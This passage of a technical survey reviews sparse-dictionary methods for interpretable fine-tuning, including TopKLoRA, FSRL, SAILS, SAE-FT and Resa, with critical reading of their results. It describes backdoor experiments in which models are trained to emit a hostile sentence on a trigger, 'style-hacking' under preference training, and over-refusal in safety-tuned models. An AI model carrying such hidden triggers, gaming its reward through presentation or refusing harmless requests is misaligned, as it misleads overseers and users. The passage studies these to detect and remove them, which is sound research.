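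Suppose r = 2, the two units have values 1.4 and 0.8, and the columns of B are b₁ and b₂. Leaving out the constant α/r, the adapter adds 1.4b₁ + 0.8b₂. Now let M replace the two units with their sum and their difference. The new units have values 2.2 and 0.6, and the new columns are (b₁ + b₂)/2 and (b₁ − b₂)/2, so the adapter still adds 1.4b₁ + 0.8b₂. If the first unit responded only to questions about cooking and the second only to questions about law, both new units respond to both subjects. The task loss is the same for all of these versions, so minimizing it does not favor the readable one.

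With r = 1, M is a single number and can change only the scale and sign of the one unit. That unit must represent everything the adapter learns for its weight matrix. *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which such units were about as polysemantic as ordinary neurons.

### How TopKLoRA works

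Marek Masiak and others proposed TopKLoRA in a 2025 workshop paper, which gave first results on task performance and on automatic descriptions of the units. The full method followed in October 2026. It changes the adapter's output from (α/r)BAx to

(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax))

The 2026 version adds a ReLU. With both the ReLU and Top-K, the units can no longer be mixed without changing the adapter's output. In the example above with k = 1, the original adapter keeps the unit at 1.4 and adds 1.4b₁, while the mixed version keeps the unit at 2.2 and adds 1.1b₁ + 1.1b₂. In general, the only changes that preserve the output are reordering the units or multiplying them all by the same positive number and dividing B by it. Multiplying just one unit could move it into or out of the top k.

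Each unit pairs a condition, its row a_i of A, with a steering direction, its column b_i of B. If the unit's activation is among the k largest, the adapter adds (α/r) · ReLU(a_i · x) · b_i. The adapter therefore acts like a set of steering vectors that switch on for particular inputs, with at most k active in each adapted matrix.

The formula resembles a Top-K SAE, but TopKLoRA trains only on the fine-tuning task's loss, with no reconstruction term. Its units therefore represent what fine-tuning adds, unlike an SAE's latents, which describe what the model already represents. The adapter is also far narrower than an SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, Masiak and colleagues use r = 64 for activations with 2,304 dimensions.

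Each layer of Gemma-2-2B has seven weight matrices to adapt, four in the attention block and three in the MLP. With r = 64 and k = 8, each layer has 448 adapter units, of which at most 56 are active on any token. Nine adapted layers have 4,032 units, of which at most 504 are active.

To prevent dead units, Masiak and colleagues use the hard Top-K selection to compute the output but a smooth approximation to compute gradients, so that units outside the top k can also learn. This may be unnecessary, because in a test on one layer with two training runs, plain Top-K learned the task about as well and left at most 5 of the 448 units unused, compared with 7 for the smooth version.

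### Finding and removing a planted behaviour

Masiak and colleagues tested whether a sparse adapter makes an unwanted behaviour easier to remove. They fine-tuned models to follow instructions and to repeat a hostile sentence whenever the prompt contained a trigger. Hidden behaviours like this can survive later safety training, so it would be useful to find the units responsible and switch them off.

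The search uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the trigger. Each unit gets a score for its part in the difference, which is the change in its value between the two prompts multiplied by the average effect of such a change on the model's preference for the hostile answer. The search then goes through the units from the lowest score to the highest and discards a unit only if the remaining set still passes two tests:

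- Setting every unit in the set to zero stops the behaviour completely.
- Keeping only this set, with the rest of the adapter at zero, produces the behaviour about as often as the full adapter does.

A final check applies both tests to 1,000 new prompts at a series of fixed sizes and reports the smallest set that passes.

To measure the damage to instruction-following, a language model rated answers from 1 to 5. Retention is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that is left after the removal:

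retention = (s_removed − s_base) / (s_tuned − s_base)

For example, Gemma-2-2B with nine adapted layers scored 1.02 before fine-tuning, 3.15 after it, and 3.06 with the units responsible for the hostile behaviour turned off, a retention of 0.96. Models that never learned the hostile behaviour scored 3.14.

The table compares TopKLoRA with ordinary (dense) LoRA of the same rank. Set size is a percentage of the adapter's units, and each figure is the median of five training runs.

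| Model | Layers adapted | Set size, dense | Set size, TopKLoRA | Retention, dense | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | One | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | All | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | One | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | All | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

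With adapters on nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, the set had 300 of the 4,032 units in TopKLoRA and 2,800 in dense LoRA. Switching off 300 random units of the sparse adapter left the behaviour intact, but switching off 2,800 random units of the dense one usually stopped it. The dense search therefore showed little more than that the behaviour depends on most of the adapter. With the sparse sets switched off, no adapter produced the hostile phrase more than three times on 4,000 further prompts containing the trigger.

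When the adapter covered a single layer, the removal usually destroyed most of what the two smaller models had learned, even with a sparse adapter, although Qwen2.5-7B kept its instruction-following. When the adapter covered every layer, dense LoRA typically did as well as TopKLoRA, whose main advantage was consistency. On Gemma-2-2B, TopKLoRA's retention ranged from 1.00 to 1.06 over the five runs, compared with 0.21 to 1.05 for dense LoRA.

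### How much of the advantage comes from Top-K

The comparison puts dense LoRA at a disadvantage, because the share of units involved depends on the arbitrary matrix M. A behaviour might need only one direction in a 64-dimensional bottleneck, but a random rotation would spread that direction over all 64 units. A search that can only switch whole units on or off would then return a large set. A stronger baseline would first find the best directions in the dense adapter and then count them.

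A side experiment suggests that the ReLU may account for much of the improvement. Masiak and colleagues varied k in nine-layer adapters for Gemma-2-2B. At k = 64, Top-K keeps everything, leaving only the ReLU. Two of the three runs at that setting produced a valid set, with median size 13.7% and retention 0.73. At k = 8, all three did, with median size 5.0% and retention 1.00. Top-K clearly helps, but 13.7% is still far below the 69.4% for dense LoRA. These runs used an earlier setup and a different judge, so the figures are only roughly comparable with the table.

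The search also considered only the 2,500 highest-scoring units for TopKLoRA, but all units for dense LoRA. This could have made the sparse sets somewhat smaller in the larger adapters. It can't explain the whole gap, because the sparse set was still much smaller in a one-layer adapter, which has fewer than 2,500 units, so both searches covered all of them.

The set the search finds is one of several that would work. When Masiak and colleagues repeated the search in random order on one-layer adapters, the surviving sets were three times as large. Their typical overlap with the original sets was 14% (the units in both sets as a share of the units in either), compared with about 3% by chance. But the search does find units that matter. In other nine-layer models, they allowed only 8 of the 64 units in each matrix to learn the hostile behaviour. In the median run, 98% of the units the search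 found were among those 8 per matrix, which make up 12.5% of the adapter.

The main limitation for a developer worried about hidden behaviour is that they must already know the trigger, because the search compares prompts with and without it. The experiments also used a fixed tag as the trigger and a fixed sentence as the response, which is simpler than most behaviour a developer would want to remove, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters. Masiak and colleagues did not study what the individual units respond to. TopKLoRA's units have a definite identity, unlike those in ordinary LoRA, but the 2026 experiments don't show that a person could name them.

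### Training edits to an existing dictionary

A published SAE already comes with descriptions of its latents, so another option is to freeze it and train only how the model uses it. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders for a More Interpretable RLHF* proposed learning two numbers for each latent, a scale c_i and an offset d_i. If u_i is the latent's score before the ReLU, its new value is

z_i = ReLU(c_i u_i + d_i)

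For an SAE with 2,048 latents, this means training 4,096 numbers. The experiment trained them for Pythia-70M on arithmetic questions, but the model's loss stayed at 6.270. The SAE was a poor match because it came from a version of the model fine-tuned on chess. The changes were easy to read even though they didn't improve the model. Training raised a latent for colons more than any other, and every question in the data contained two colons.

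Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), which Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, introduced, lets the edit depend on the input. At one layer, a trained matrix W_a and offset b_a turn the activation x into a proposed edit for every latent, u = W_a x + b_a. Each latent also has a learned threshold τ_i, and the method shrinks the proposals towards zero by that amount:

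v_i = sign(u_i) · ReLU(|u_i| − τ_i)

Proposals smaller than the threshold disappear, so most latents stay unchanged. The rest can go up or down. If z is the vector of the SAE's latents, the edited activation is

z′ = ReLU(z + v)

x′ = x + W_dec(z′ − z)

For example, three latents might have values 0, 2 and 0, thresholds of 0.5, and proposals of 2, −1.2 and −0.9. The edits are then 1.5, −0.7 and −0.4, and the new values are 1.5, 1.3 and 0. The third latent stays at zero because the ReLU prevents negative values. As in clamping, whatever the SAE does not reconstruct stays in x.

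A later weight matrix W outputs Wx + W·W_dec(z′ − z), so the edit has the same effect as a low-rank change to W that varies with the input. Ferrao and colleagues use this to describe FSRL as a restricted form of LoRA, with a rank no higher than the number of edited latents. The frozen decoder serves as LoRA's B matrix. Because its columns can't change, training can't mix the latents, and each one keeps its description.

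### FSRL compared with full preference tuning

Ferrao and colleagues trained FSRL on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They used SimPO, a method that normally fine-tunes the whole model. Let ℓ_w and ℓ_l be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss is

L = −log σ(β(ℓ_w − ℓ_l) − γ)

With β = 10 and γ = 5, the loss becomes small only when ℓ_w exceeds ℓ_l by more than 0.5. An L1 penalty on v keeps the edits sparse. The model only scores existing answers during this training and doesn't write any of its own, despite the method's name.

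The experiments used instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models and Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of primary-school mathematics problems.

| Model | Version | Preference loss | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Unchanged | 6.99 | 30.1% | 55.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Full SimPO | 2.19 | 50.3% | 61.4% | 4.4% |
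| Gemma-2-2B | FSRL | 2.58 | 42.0% | 56.1% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unchanged | 6.09 | 33.9% | 61.0% | 75.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Full SimPO | 2.74 | 58.2% | 59.4% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | FSRL | 2.46 | 43.7% | 62.1% | 0.0% |

FSRL came close to full fine-tuning on the preference loss for the smaller model and did better for the larger one, where the comparison model was a public checkpoint that Ferrao and colleagues had not trained. With a fixed steering vector, the smaller model's loss was still 5.39, so letting the edit depend on the input made a large difference. The apparent gains on MMLU are less reliable, because the unchanged model scored 30.1%, far below the 52.2% that Cho and colleagues measured for Gemma-2-2B. Training may mostly have taught the models to handle the test's format.

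The model's answers got worse despite the low loss. On AlpacaEval, the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference model's fell with FSRL from 8.5% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 34.7% to 0.2% for the larger one. In one published sample, FSRL ran words together without spaces and inserted stray symbols. Since the loss only compares the probabilities of two existing answers, an adapter can lower it while ruining the text the model itself writes. SimPO also has no term that keeps the tuned model close to the original. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that FSRL therefore pushed some latents to extreme values.

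Editing latents doesn't have to damage the model this much. An earlier version of FSRL on the smaller model used a different SAE and allowed negative latent values. It reached almost the same preference loss (2.60) and still solved 44% of the GSM8K problems, but it edited about 360 latents per token, compared with 95 in the final version. Ferrao and colleagues preferred the final version because it was sparser and its latents had published descriptions. That choice may have sacrificed most of the model's remaining mathematical ability for readability, although either the change of SAE or the ban on negative values could be the cause.

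They also used the earlier version to test a fixed budget, keeping only the largest edits for each input. The best budget allowed edits to 1.6% of the latents and gave a loss of 2.69. The learned thresholds gave a loss of 2.60 and edited 0.55% of the latents on average. A fixed budget probably has the same weakness here as a fixed k in an SAE.

### What FSRL's edits revealed

To see what the preference data had taught the adapter, Ferrao and colleagues used a language model to sort the latents by their descriptions. One group covered style, such as punctuation, lists and headings. Another covered alignment concepts such as honesty, harm and refusal. They then switched off the adapter's edits to one group at a time.

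| Edits switched off | Loss, Gemma-2-2B | Loss, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

On the smaller model, the style edits accounted for most of the improvement over the unchanged model, while the alignment edits hardly mattered. The difference between style and alignment edits was smaller on the larger model, which had 1,889 style latents and 2,920 alignment latents. In a human check, only about half of the latents in the alignment group belonged there. Ferrao and colleagues estimate that if the mislabelled latents had no effect, style would still matter at least three times as much as alignment per latent on the larger model.

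They call this "style-hacking" and conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a substitute for quality. This fits the DSPA result, where the edits also mostly changed the flow of conversation. But style latents have an advantage unrelated to what people prefer, because every answer contains punctuation and only some raise a question of honesty. If few pairs in the data differ in honesty, edits to honesty latents can't lower the loss much.

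It is also uncertain whether full fine-tuning works the same way. On Gemma-2-9B, full SimPO preserved the model's mathematical ability and FSRL destroyed it, so they must have changed the model differently. The adapter's edits are good evidence of how it lowered the loss, but weaker evidence of what preference training does in general.

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not edit style latents. The AlpacaEval scores recovered slightly, to 2.9% and 5.6%. TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1% on the smaller model and from 62.1% to 62.8% on the larger one. GSM8K rose from 0% to 18.6% on the larger model but fell from 7.1% to 2.0% on the smaller one. Style edits were therefore a real cause of the damage, as reading the adapters' edits had suggested, but blocking them repaired only a small part of it.

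### Building the selection into the network

FSRL depends on an SAE trained after the model, so the SAE's latents may not match anything in the model. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by making the model's own activations sparse. They train a transformer from scratch in which every layer except the last two keeps only the 64 largest numbers in its activation. Each remaining number works like an SAE latent, and there is no reconstruction error because no separate SAE reconstructs the activations.

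Training starts with ordinary dense activations and introduces the selection gradually. If f(x) is the layer's usual output, the activation is

y = αf(x) + (1 − α)TopK(f(x))

The top 64 numbers keep their full value, and the others are multiplied by α, which falls from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training.

Individual units became more selective than in a dense model. Takahashi and colleagues measured the entropy of each unit's activation over the vocabulary, which is lower when fewer tokens account for most of the activation. The average was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers and mostly between 8 and 9.5 in a dense model. Because all layers share the same coordinates, they could follow a unit that responded to "work" through the network and through training. At first it responded to the word only in the lower layers, and later in almost all of them. Such tracking is difficult with separately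 trained SAEs because their latents have no common numbering.

Raising a single unit could also steer the text. Raising the "work" unit produced a story about engines and a power plant, but raising a unit for numbers produced little more than a string of number words. These are selected examples, reported without success rates.

The sparse models were clearly worse at language tasks. The table shows the largest pair of models, which each had 24 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers and were trained on about 20 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

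| Test | Dense | Top-K | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | 9.3 | 11.6 | n/a |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 11.7 | 22.0 | n/a |
| ARC-Easy | 64.1% | 32.6% | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.5% | 21.4% | 25% |
| HellaSwag | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |
| WinoGrande | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |
| LAMBADA | 38.8% | 35.1% | n/a |

Only the last three tests support Takahashi and colleagues' description of the accuracies as competitive, with differences of just a few points, and on two of those even the dense model is barely better than guessing. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the sparse model lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. The smallest dense model, with 8 layers and half the width, scored 50.0%. On held-out text, the large sparse model predicted about as well as a dense one of half its width, so the selection worsened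 prediction about as much as halving the size of every activation.

The models have at most about a billion parameters, and it is unknown whether the loss shrinks with scale. A TopK model also has only one unit per activation dimension, 2,048 here, while an SAE for a layer of that size can have tens of thousands of directions.

### Parameters, speed and quality

The computation figures in this table are estimates from the sizes of the matrices, and real slowdowns also depend on the software.

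| Method | Trained parameters | Extra computation per token |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, r = 64 | 29 million | None after merging |
| TopKLoRA, same layers and rank | 29 million | About 1% |
| FSRL on Gemma-2-2B, 65,536 latents | 151 million | Up to 12% |
| FSRL on Gemma-2-9B, 16,384 latents | 59 million | About 1% |
| TopK language model | All, up to about 1 billion | Only the selection |

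A user can merge an ordinary LoRA update into the model's weights and run the model at its original speed. A TopKLoRA adapter has to stay separate because the units it selects depend on the input. This adds a little computation, but it also lets the user switch off single units later.

FSRL is large for an adapter. Its matrix needs a row for every latent, so its size depends on the width of the SAE, and on Gemma-2-2B the number of trained parameters is about 6% of the model's total. Training still took less memory than full fine-tuning (52 GB against 93 GB) and about half the time per pass over the data. SAILS, SAE-FT and Resa use the dictionary only during training, which avoids the extra computation at inference.

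The published figures don't show whether TopKLoRA learns a task as well as dense LoRA, because retention is measured only against each adapter's own score before the removal. Anyone who already fine-tunes with LoRA can find out with little extra work by training both at the same rank and comparing them on held-out examples. If the scores are close, the sparse adapter is the better choice when someone may later need to trace or undo part of what it learned. FSRL is better suited to inspecting preference data than to producing a model for use. TopK language models are still research prototypes.

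## Using a trained dictionary to guide ordinary fine-tuning

A dictionary can also guide fine-tuning without being part of the finished model. Researchers have used SAEs this way to set LoRA's starting values, limit what fine-tuning may change, train a model around an inserted SAE, and pick training examples.

### Starting LoRA from safety-related directions

LoRA's matrix B usually starts at zero, so training has to find which output directions are useful. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead fill B with directions from an SAE. They use this method, called SAILS, to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

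They first run the model on safe and unsafe answers and keep the latents whose average activations differ most between the two sets. They then apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the decoder directions of those latents to find the directions along which they vary most. The 16 leading directions, each scaled to a length of 0.1, become the starting columns of B. Training then proceeds as in ordinary LoRA, and B is free to change.

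The training set had 11,532 conversations in which a model stayed safe while someone tried to provoke it, plus 2,883 ordinary instructions. Another language model rated the test answers from 1 (complete refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 1 and 2 counted as safe. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. The new requests are from a separate set of 330 harmful instructions. The attacks add computer-generated text meant to make the model comply.

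| Method | Parameters trained | Safe answers | Harm rating, new requests | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 57.6% | 3.95 | 34.0% |
| Safety prompt | None | 94.2% | 1.26 | 20.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 92.2% | 1.24 | 19.7% |
| LoRA | 0.19% | 92.4% | 1.54 | 20.3% |
| SAILS | 0.19% | 99.6% | 1.01 | 13.1% |
| Instruction-tuned release, with reinforcement learning | 100% | 98.2% | 1.00 | 13.0% |

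SAILS also beat LoRA on Gemma-2-2B (96.8% safe answers against 87.6%) and on Llama-3.1-8B (99.2% against 92.0%). The safety prompt, which requires no training, gave more safe answers on Gemma-2-9B than LoRA or full fine-tuning did, and it was only slightly behind full fine-tuning on the other two measures.

All of these tests use harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues publish some sample answers that are safe but useless. When asked how to smuggle drugs, one tuned model replied, "Who is your favorite superhero?" Wang and colleagues also tested general ability with multiple-choice questions, and scores fell less with SAILS than with the other fine-tuning methods. But the CorrSteer results showed that such scores can stay level while a model refuses many more harmless requests. Before using SAILS, a developer should test it on harmless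 requests that sound dangerous.

It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes. Unlike the LoRA baseline, SAILS starts B away from zero, using directions from the SAE. When B is zero, A receives no gradient at the first step, so any nonzero start could speed up learning. Starting B with 16 random directions of the same length would separate this effect from the SAE's contribution, but the published experiments don't include this control.

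Another reason for doubt is that the published settings keep the top 30% of latents, which would be about 4,900 for a dictionary of 16,384. That is more than the 3,584 dimensions of Gemma-2-9B's activations, so the 16 leading directions may describe the dictionary in general more than anything about safety.

The settings also list only the attention output matrix as adapted, in five of the model's 42 layers. Rank-16 adapters there would be about 0.007% of the parameters, but the reported 0.19% matches rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices in every layer. If the 0.19% figure is right, the SAE may have set the starting values of less than 2% of the adapter.

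There is some evidence that the highest-ranked latents matter. Multiplying the top 50 at one layer of the untuned Gemma-2-2B by 2.5 lowered the toxicity of its answers from 0.42 to 0.28, and weakening these latents raised toxicity. A comparison with 50 random latents would make this more convincing.

Training makes the adapter harder to interpret. PCA already mixes many latents into each column of B, and training then rotated B by an average of 54 degrees on Gemma-2-9B. An optional penalty on activations outside the chosen directions reduced the rotation to 13 degrees. On Gemma-2-2B, the penalty lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8% to 95.2%.

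### What the theorem behind SAILS proves

Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that an SAE can find the right directions where raw activations can't. Suppose that r features differ between safe and unsafe answers, and let S be the r-dimensional space spanned by their directions. The error of an estimated space U is

E = ‖P_U − P_S‖_F

where P_U and P_S are the matrices that project onto the two spaces, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If U has u dimensions and lies inside S, this works out to

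E² = u + r − 2u = r − u

The method without an SAE uses a single direction, the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations, so u = 1 and the error is √(r − 1), or about 3.87 when r is 16. More data can't reduce this error. The SAE method, however, may return r directions.

The error floor therefore comes from the number of directions each method may return. An SAE method that kept only one latent would have at least the same error, and a method without an SAE can also avoid the floor by returning more directions. Suppose r = 2, with feature directions w₁ and w₂. If requests about weapons differ from safe ones by 2w₁ + w₂ on average, and requests about fraud differ by w₁ + 2w₂, the two differences span the same plane as w₁ and w₂, so the error is zero. Pooling all the harmful requests before averaging would leave only one direction.

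The other half of the proof gives an upper limit on the SAE method's error:

E ≤ 2√r ν / (σ₀ − √r ν)

Here ν is the largest distance between a true direction and its decoder direction, and σ₀ is 1 when the true directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. With r = 16, this limit falls below 3.87 only if ν is less than about 0.165, which means every decoder direction must have a cosine similarity above 0.986 with its true direction. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data, the average similarity for Top-K was 0.64. The proof is valid under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that SAILS, using a dictionary of realistic quality, would beat a fair rival method.

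### Limiting what fine-tuning can change

SAE-FT uses the dictionary throughout training. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by finding which of several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog", is closest to it in that space. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, improves its accuracy on those photographs but often lowers it on sketches, artworks and unusual photographs of the same kinds of object.

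Morelli and colleagues trained a Top-K SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 16 on the original model's image vectors, then applied it to the tuned models to see what fine-tuning changes. In the table, CKA measures whether the similarities among a set of pictures are the same in two models, whatever coordinates the models use. Feature overlap is the share of active latents that a tuned model has in common with the original. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and tuned models. The L2 penalty adds a multiple of ‖x′ − x‖² to the loss, where x and x′ are the original and tuned vectors for a picture.

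| Model | CKA with original | Unexplained variance | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| WiSE-FT | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| L2 penalty | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

Morelli and colleagues conclude that standard fine-tuning erases about 80% of the model's concepts. The overlap of 0.19 is weak evidence for this. After standard tuning, the dictionary reconstructs the vectors worse than their average would, so it can't show which concepts remain. If fine-tuning had only rotated the whole space, every concept would survive and the overlap would still be low. Rotation doesn't affect CKA, though, so the fall in CKA to 0.40 shows that fine-tuning did more than rotate the space.

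With z and z′ as the latents for the original and tuned vectors, and n as the number of latents, the loss of SAE-FT is

L = L_class + λ₁‖(x′ − x) − W_dec(z′ − z)‖² + (λ₂/n) Σ |z′_i|

where the sum covers only the latents that were inactive on the original vector. L_class is the ordinary classification loss. The λ₁ term penalises any change in the vector that the change in the latents doesn't account for, and the λ₂ term penalises newly active latents.

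Suppose k = 2 and the original model represents a fire truck with "red paint" at 5 and "ladder" at 2. Changing these activations to 1 and 6 may correct a wrong answer, and it adds nothing to the λ₂ term. Replacing "red paint" with a new latent for wheels would increase the loss. Because the Top-K SAE always keeps k latents, a new latent can enter only if it replaces an old one, so the term also discourages dropping existing features.

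The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy on four shifted versions of it. StarFT is a competing method that also trains the text encoder. The L1 and PCA rows are further controls: L1 penalizes the sum of the absolute changes in the vector, and PCA replaces the SAE with 16 principal components of the original vectors.

| Method | ImageNet | Shifted versions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.3% | 59.5% |
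| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| StarFT | 82.9% | 64.4% |
| L1 penalty | 82.8% | 64.3% |
| L2 penalty | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| PCA penalty | 82.6% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Almost all of the improvement over standard fine-tuning comes from keeping the vectors close to their original values, which an L2 penalty does without a dictionary. SAE-FT beats L2 and PCA by 0.1 points, which is no larger than SAE-FT's standard deviation over three runs. Morelli and colleagues call the gains over direct penalties marginal and say the main benefit is finer control over which features change.

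SAE-FT and the L2 penalty also tied when the ImageNet-tuned models classified four other collections, both averaging 87.8%. The strongest evidence for SAE-FT comes from wildlife photographs taken by camera traps, where the original model does badly and has more to learn. On cameras absent from the training data, SAE-FT scored 38.1 and the L2 penalty 34.7. The standard deviation was 1.6 over three runs, so the gap suggests an advantage for SAE-FT, but more runs are needed to confirm it.

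A poorly chosen SAE can eliminate the benefit. Changing k to 8 or 32, or halving or doubling the width, lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets to between 60.7% and 62.4%, well below the accuracy with the L2 penalty. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty weights for these SAEs, and doing so might recover some of the lost accuracy. Even so, SAE-FT has four settings to tune (two penalty weights, k and the width), while the L2 penalty has one.

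The dictionary makes individual corrections easier to inspect. In one example, the original model mistook a picture of a pirate ship for a schooner, and its strongest latent represented schooners. After SAE-FT, the pirate-ship latent was strongest, and the schooner latent remained active at a lower value.

SAE-FT trains the whole image encoder and a classifier on top of it, so it isn't a form of PEFT. It also keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder in memory during training. Total training time over ten passes through ImageNet rose by about 5%, including the time to train the SAE.

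### Reading a tuned model with the old dictionary

An unexplained variance of 1.28 is a reason to doubt that an SAE trained before fine-tuning can be used to monitor the fine-tuned model. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) looks for the same problem in language models. It adapts Gemma-2-9B with LoRA, subtracts the original activations from the adapted ones, and feeds the differences to Gemma Scope dictionaries. At every layer tested, the reconstruction error was larger than the difference being reconstructed.

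This is partly to be expected, because Gemma Scope was trained to reconstruct whole activations, and an encoder's offset and thresholds make little sense when applied to the difference between two activations. Reconstructing the adapted activations directly would be a fairer test.

Prasanth K also trained new SAEs on the differences and compared their decoder directions with Gemma Scope's. The average similarity to the nearest old direction was about 0.07. The best match among 16,384 random directions, the number in the old dictionary, would typically score about 0.066 in 3,584 dimensions, which is also the median that the study reports. The new directions therefore show almost no relation to the old ones, though an undertrained SAE would give the same result. The study describes the average as slightly above chance, but it defines chance as the similarity between two random directions, which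 doesn't account for picking the best of 16,384. To check an old dictionary after fine-tuning, a user can measure its unexplained variance and added loss on the tuned model, and retrain it if either has risen much.

### Training a model to work with an inserted SAE

Most attempts to reduce the added loss from an SAE's reconstructions change the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE as it is and adapt the language model. They insert the frozen SAE after one layer, add LoRA adapters and minimise

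L = KL(ŷ, y)

where ŷ is the adapted model's prediction with the SAE in place and y is the original model's prediction without it. With a Top-K SAE, they can adapt every layer, since exactly k latents stay active whatever the earlier layers do. With a JumpReLU SAE, changes to the earlier layers could alter the number of active latents, so they adapt only the later ones.

On Gemma 2 models with Gemma Scope SAEs, training on 15 million tokens removed 30 to 55% of the loss added by the SAE. Adapting only the layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the reduction from adapting all later layers, which suggests that much of the correction is simple. Predictions became worse on 37% of tokens.

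The method is also 3 to 20 times faster than end-to-end SAE training at reaching the same loss, as measured for a Top-K SAE on Gemma-2-2B. It helps most when several SAEs run at once, which is necessary for tracing how latents in one layer affect those in another. With seven SAEs running in Llama-3.1-8B, adaptation reduced the prediction loss from 7.83 to 2.78.

Here the SAE is meant to stay in the model, but Chen and colleagues also removed it to check whether the adapters had harmed the model. The table compares the original model with the adapted one, both without the SAE. In HellaSwag, the model has to choose the most sensible ending to a short passage.

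| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 49.3% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| MMLU, adapted | 50.0% | 68.8% | 72.7% |
| HellaSwag, original | 55.0% | 61.2% | 65.3% |
| HellaSwag, adapted | 56.0% | 61.9% | 65.5% |

Five of the six scores rose slightly, but the largest change was a fall of 1.2 points on MMLU for Gemma-2-9B. Each score has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so most of the changes could be chance. The adapters seem to do little harm, but these results give little reason to expect a large improvement from this kind of training.

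### Eliciting reasoning for about a dollar

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind SAILS, report a large improvement. They fine-tune R1-Distill, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters that already writes out its reasoning before answering. First they train a Top-K SAE on a middle layer of a source model while that model reads mathematics questions with their correct answers but no worked solutions. They then insert the frozen SAE into R1-Distill and train LoRA adapters so that the model's predictions with the SAE match its predictions without it. Finally, they remove the SAE and keep the adapters. Training takes about 20 minutes on two graphics cards and costs about $1.

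The table gives average scores on six mathematics and science tests. Tina is a version of R1-Distill that the same group had trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill, unchanged | 41.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers | 39.0% |
| Resa with an existing general-purpose SAE | 45.0% |
| Resa with a new SAE trained on R1-Distill | 48.1% |
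| Tina | 48.2% |

*Resa* reports in its summary that the method keeps over 97% of the performance of reinforcement learning. Since the unchanged model already reaches 86% of Tina's score, it is more informative to compare how much each method improves on that model. Resa achieved 99% of Tina's improvement with this set of questions and 87% with another.

Ordinary fine-tuning differs from Resa in more than the SAE, so its poor result does not prove, as Wang and colleagues claim, that the SAE is the critical ingredient. Each training example puts the bare answer where the model would normally reason. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce that answer, so the model may learn to skip its reasoning. Resa's loss compares the model's predictions with one another and never rewards it for copying the answer. A better control would run Resa's training with a randomly initialised SAE, or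 replace the SAE with random noise that degrades the model as much.

This training helps even after the SAE is removed, which is puzzling because nothing in the loss rewards correct reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that the SAE stores the source model's reasoning features, and that adapting to it makes the target model's activations more like those features.

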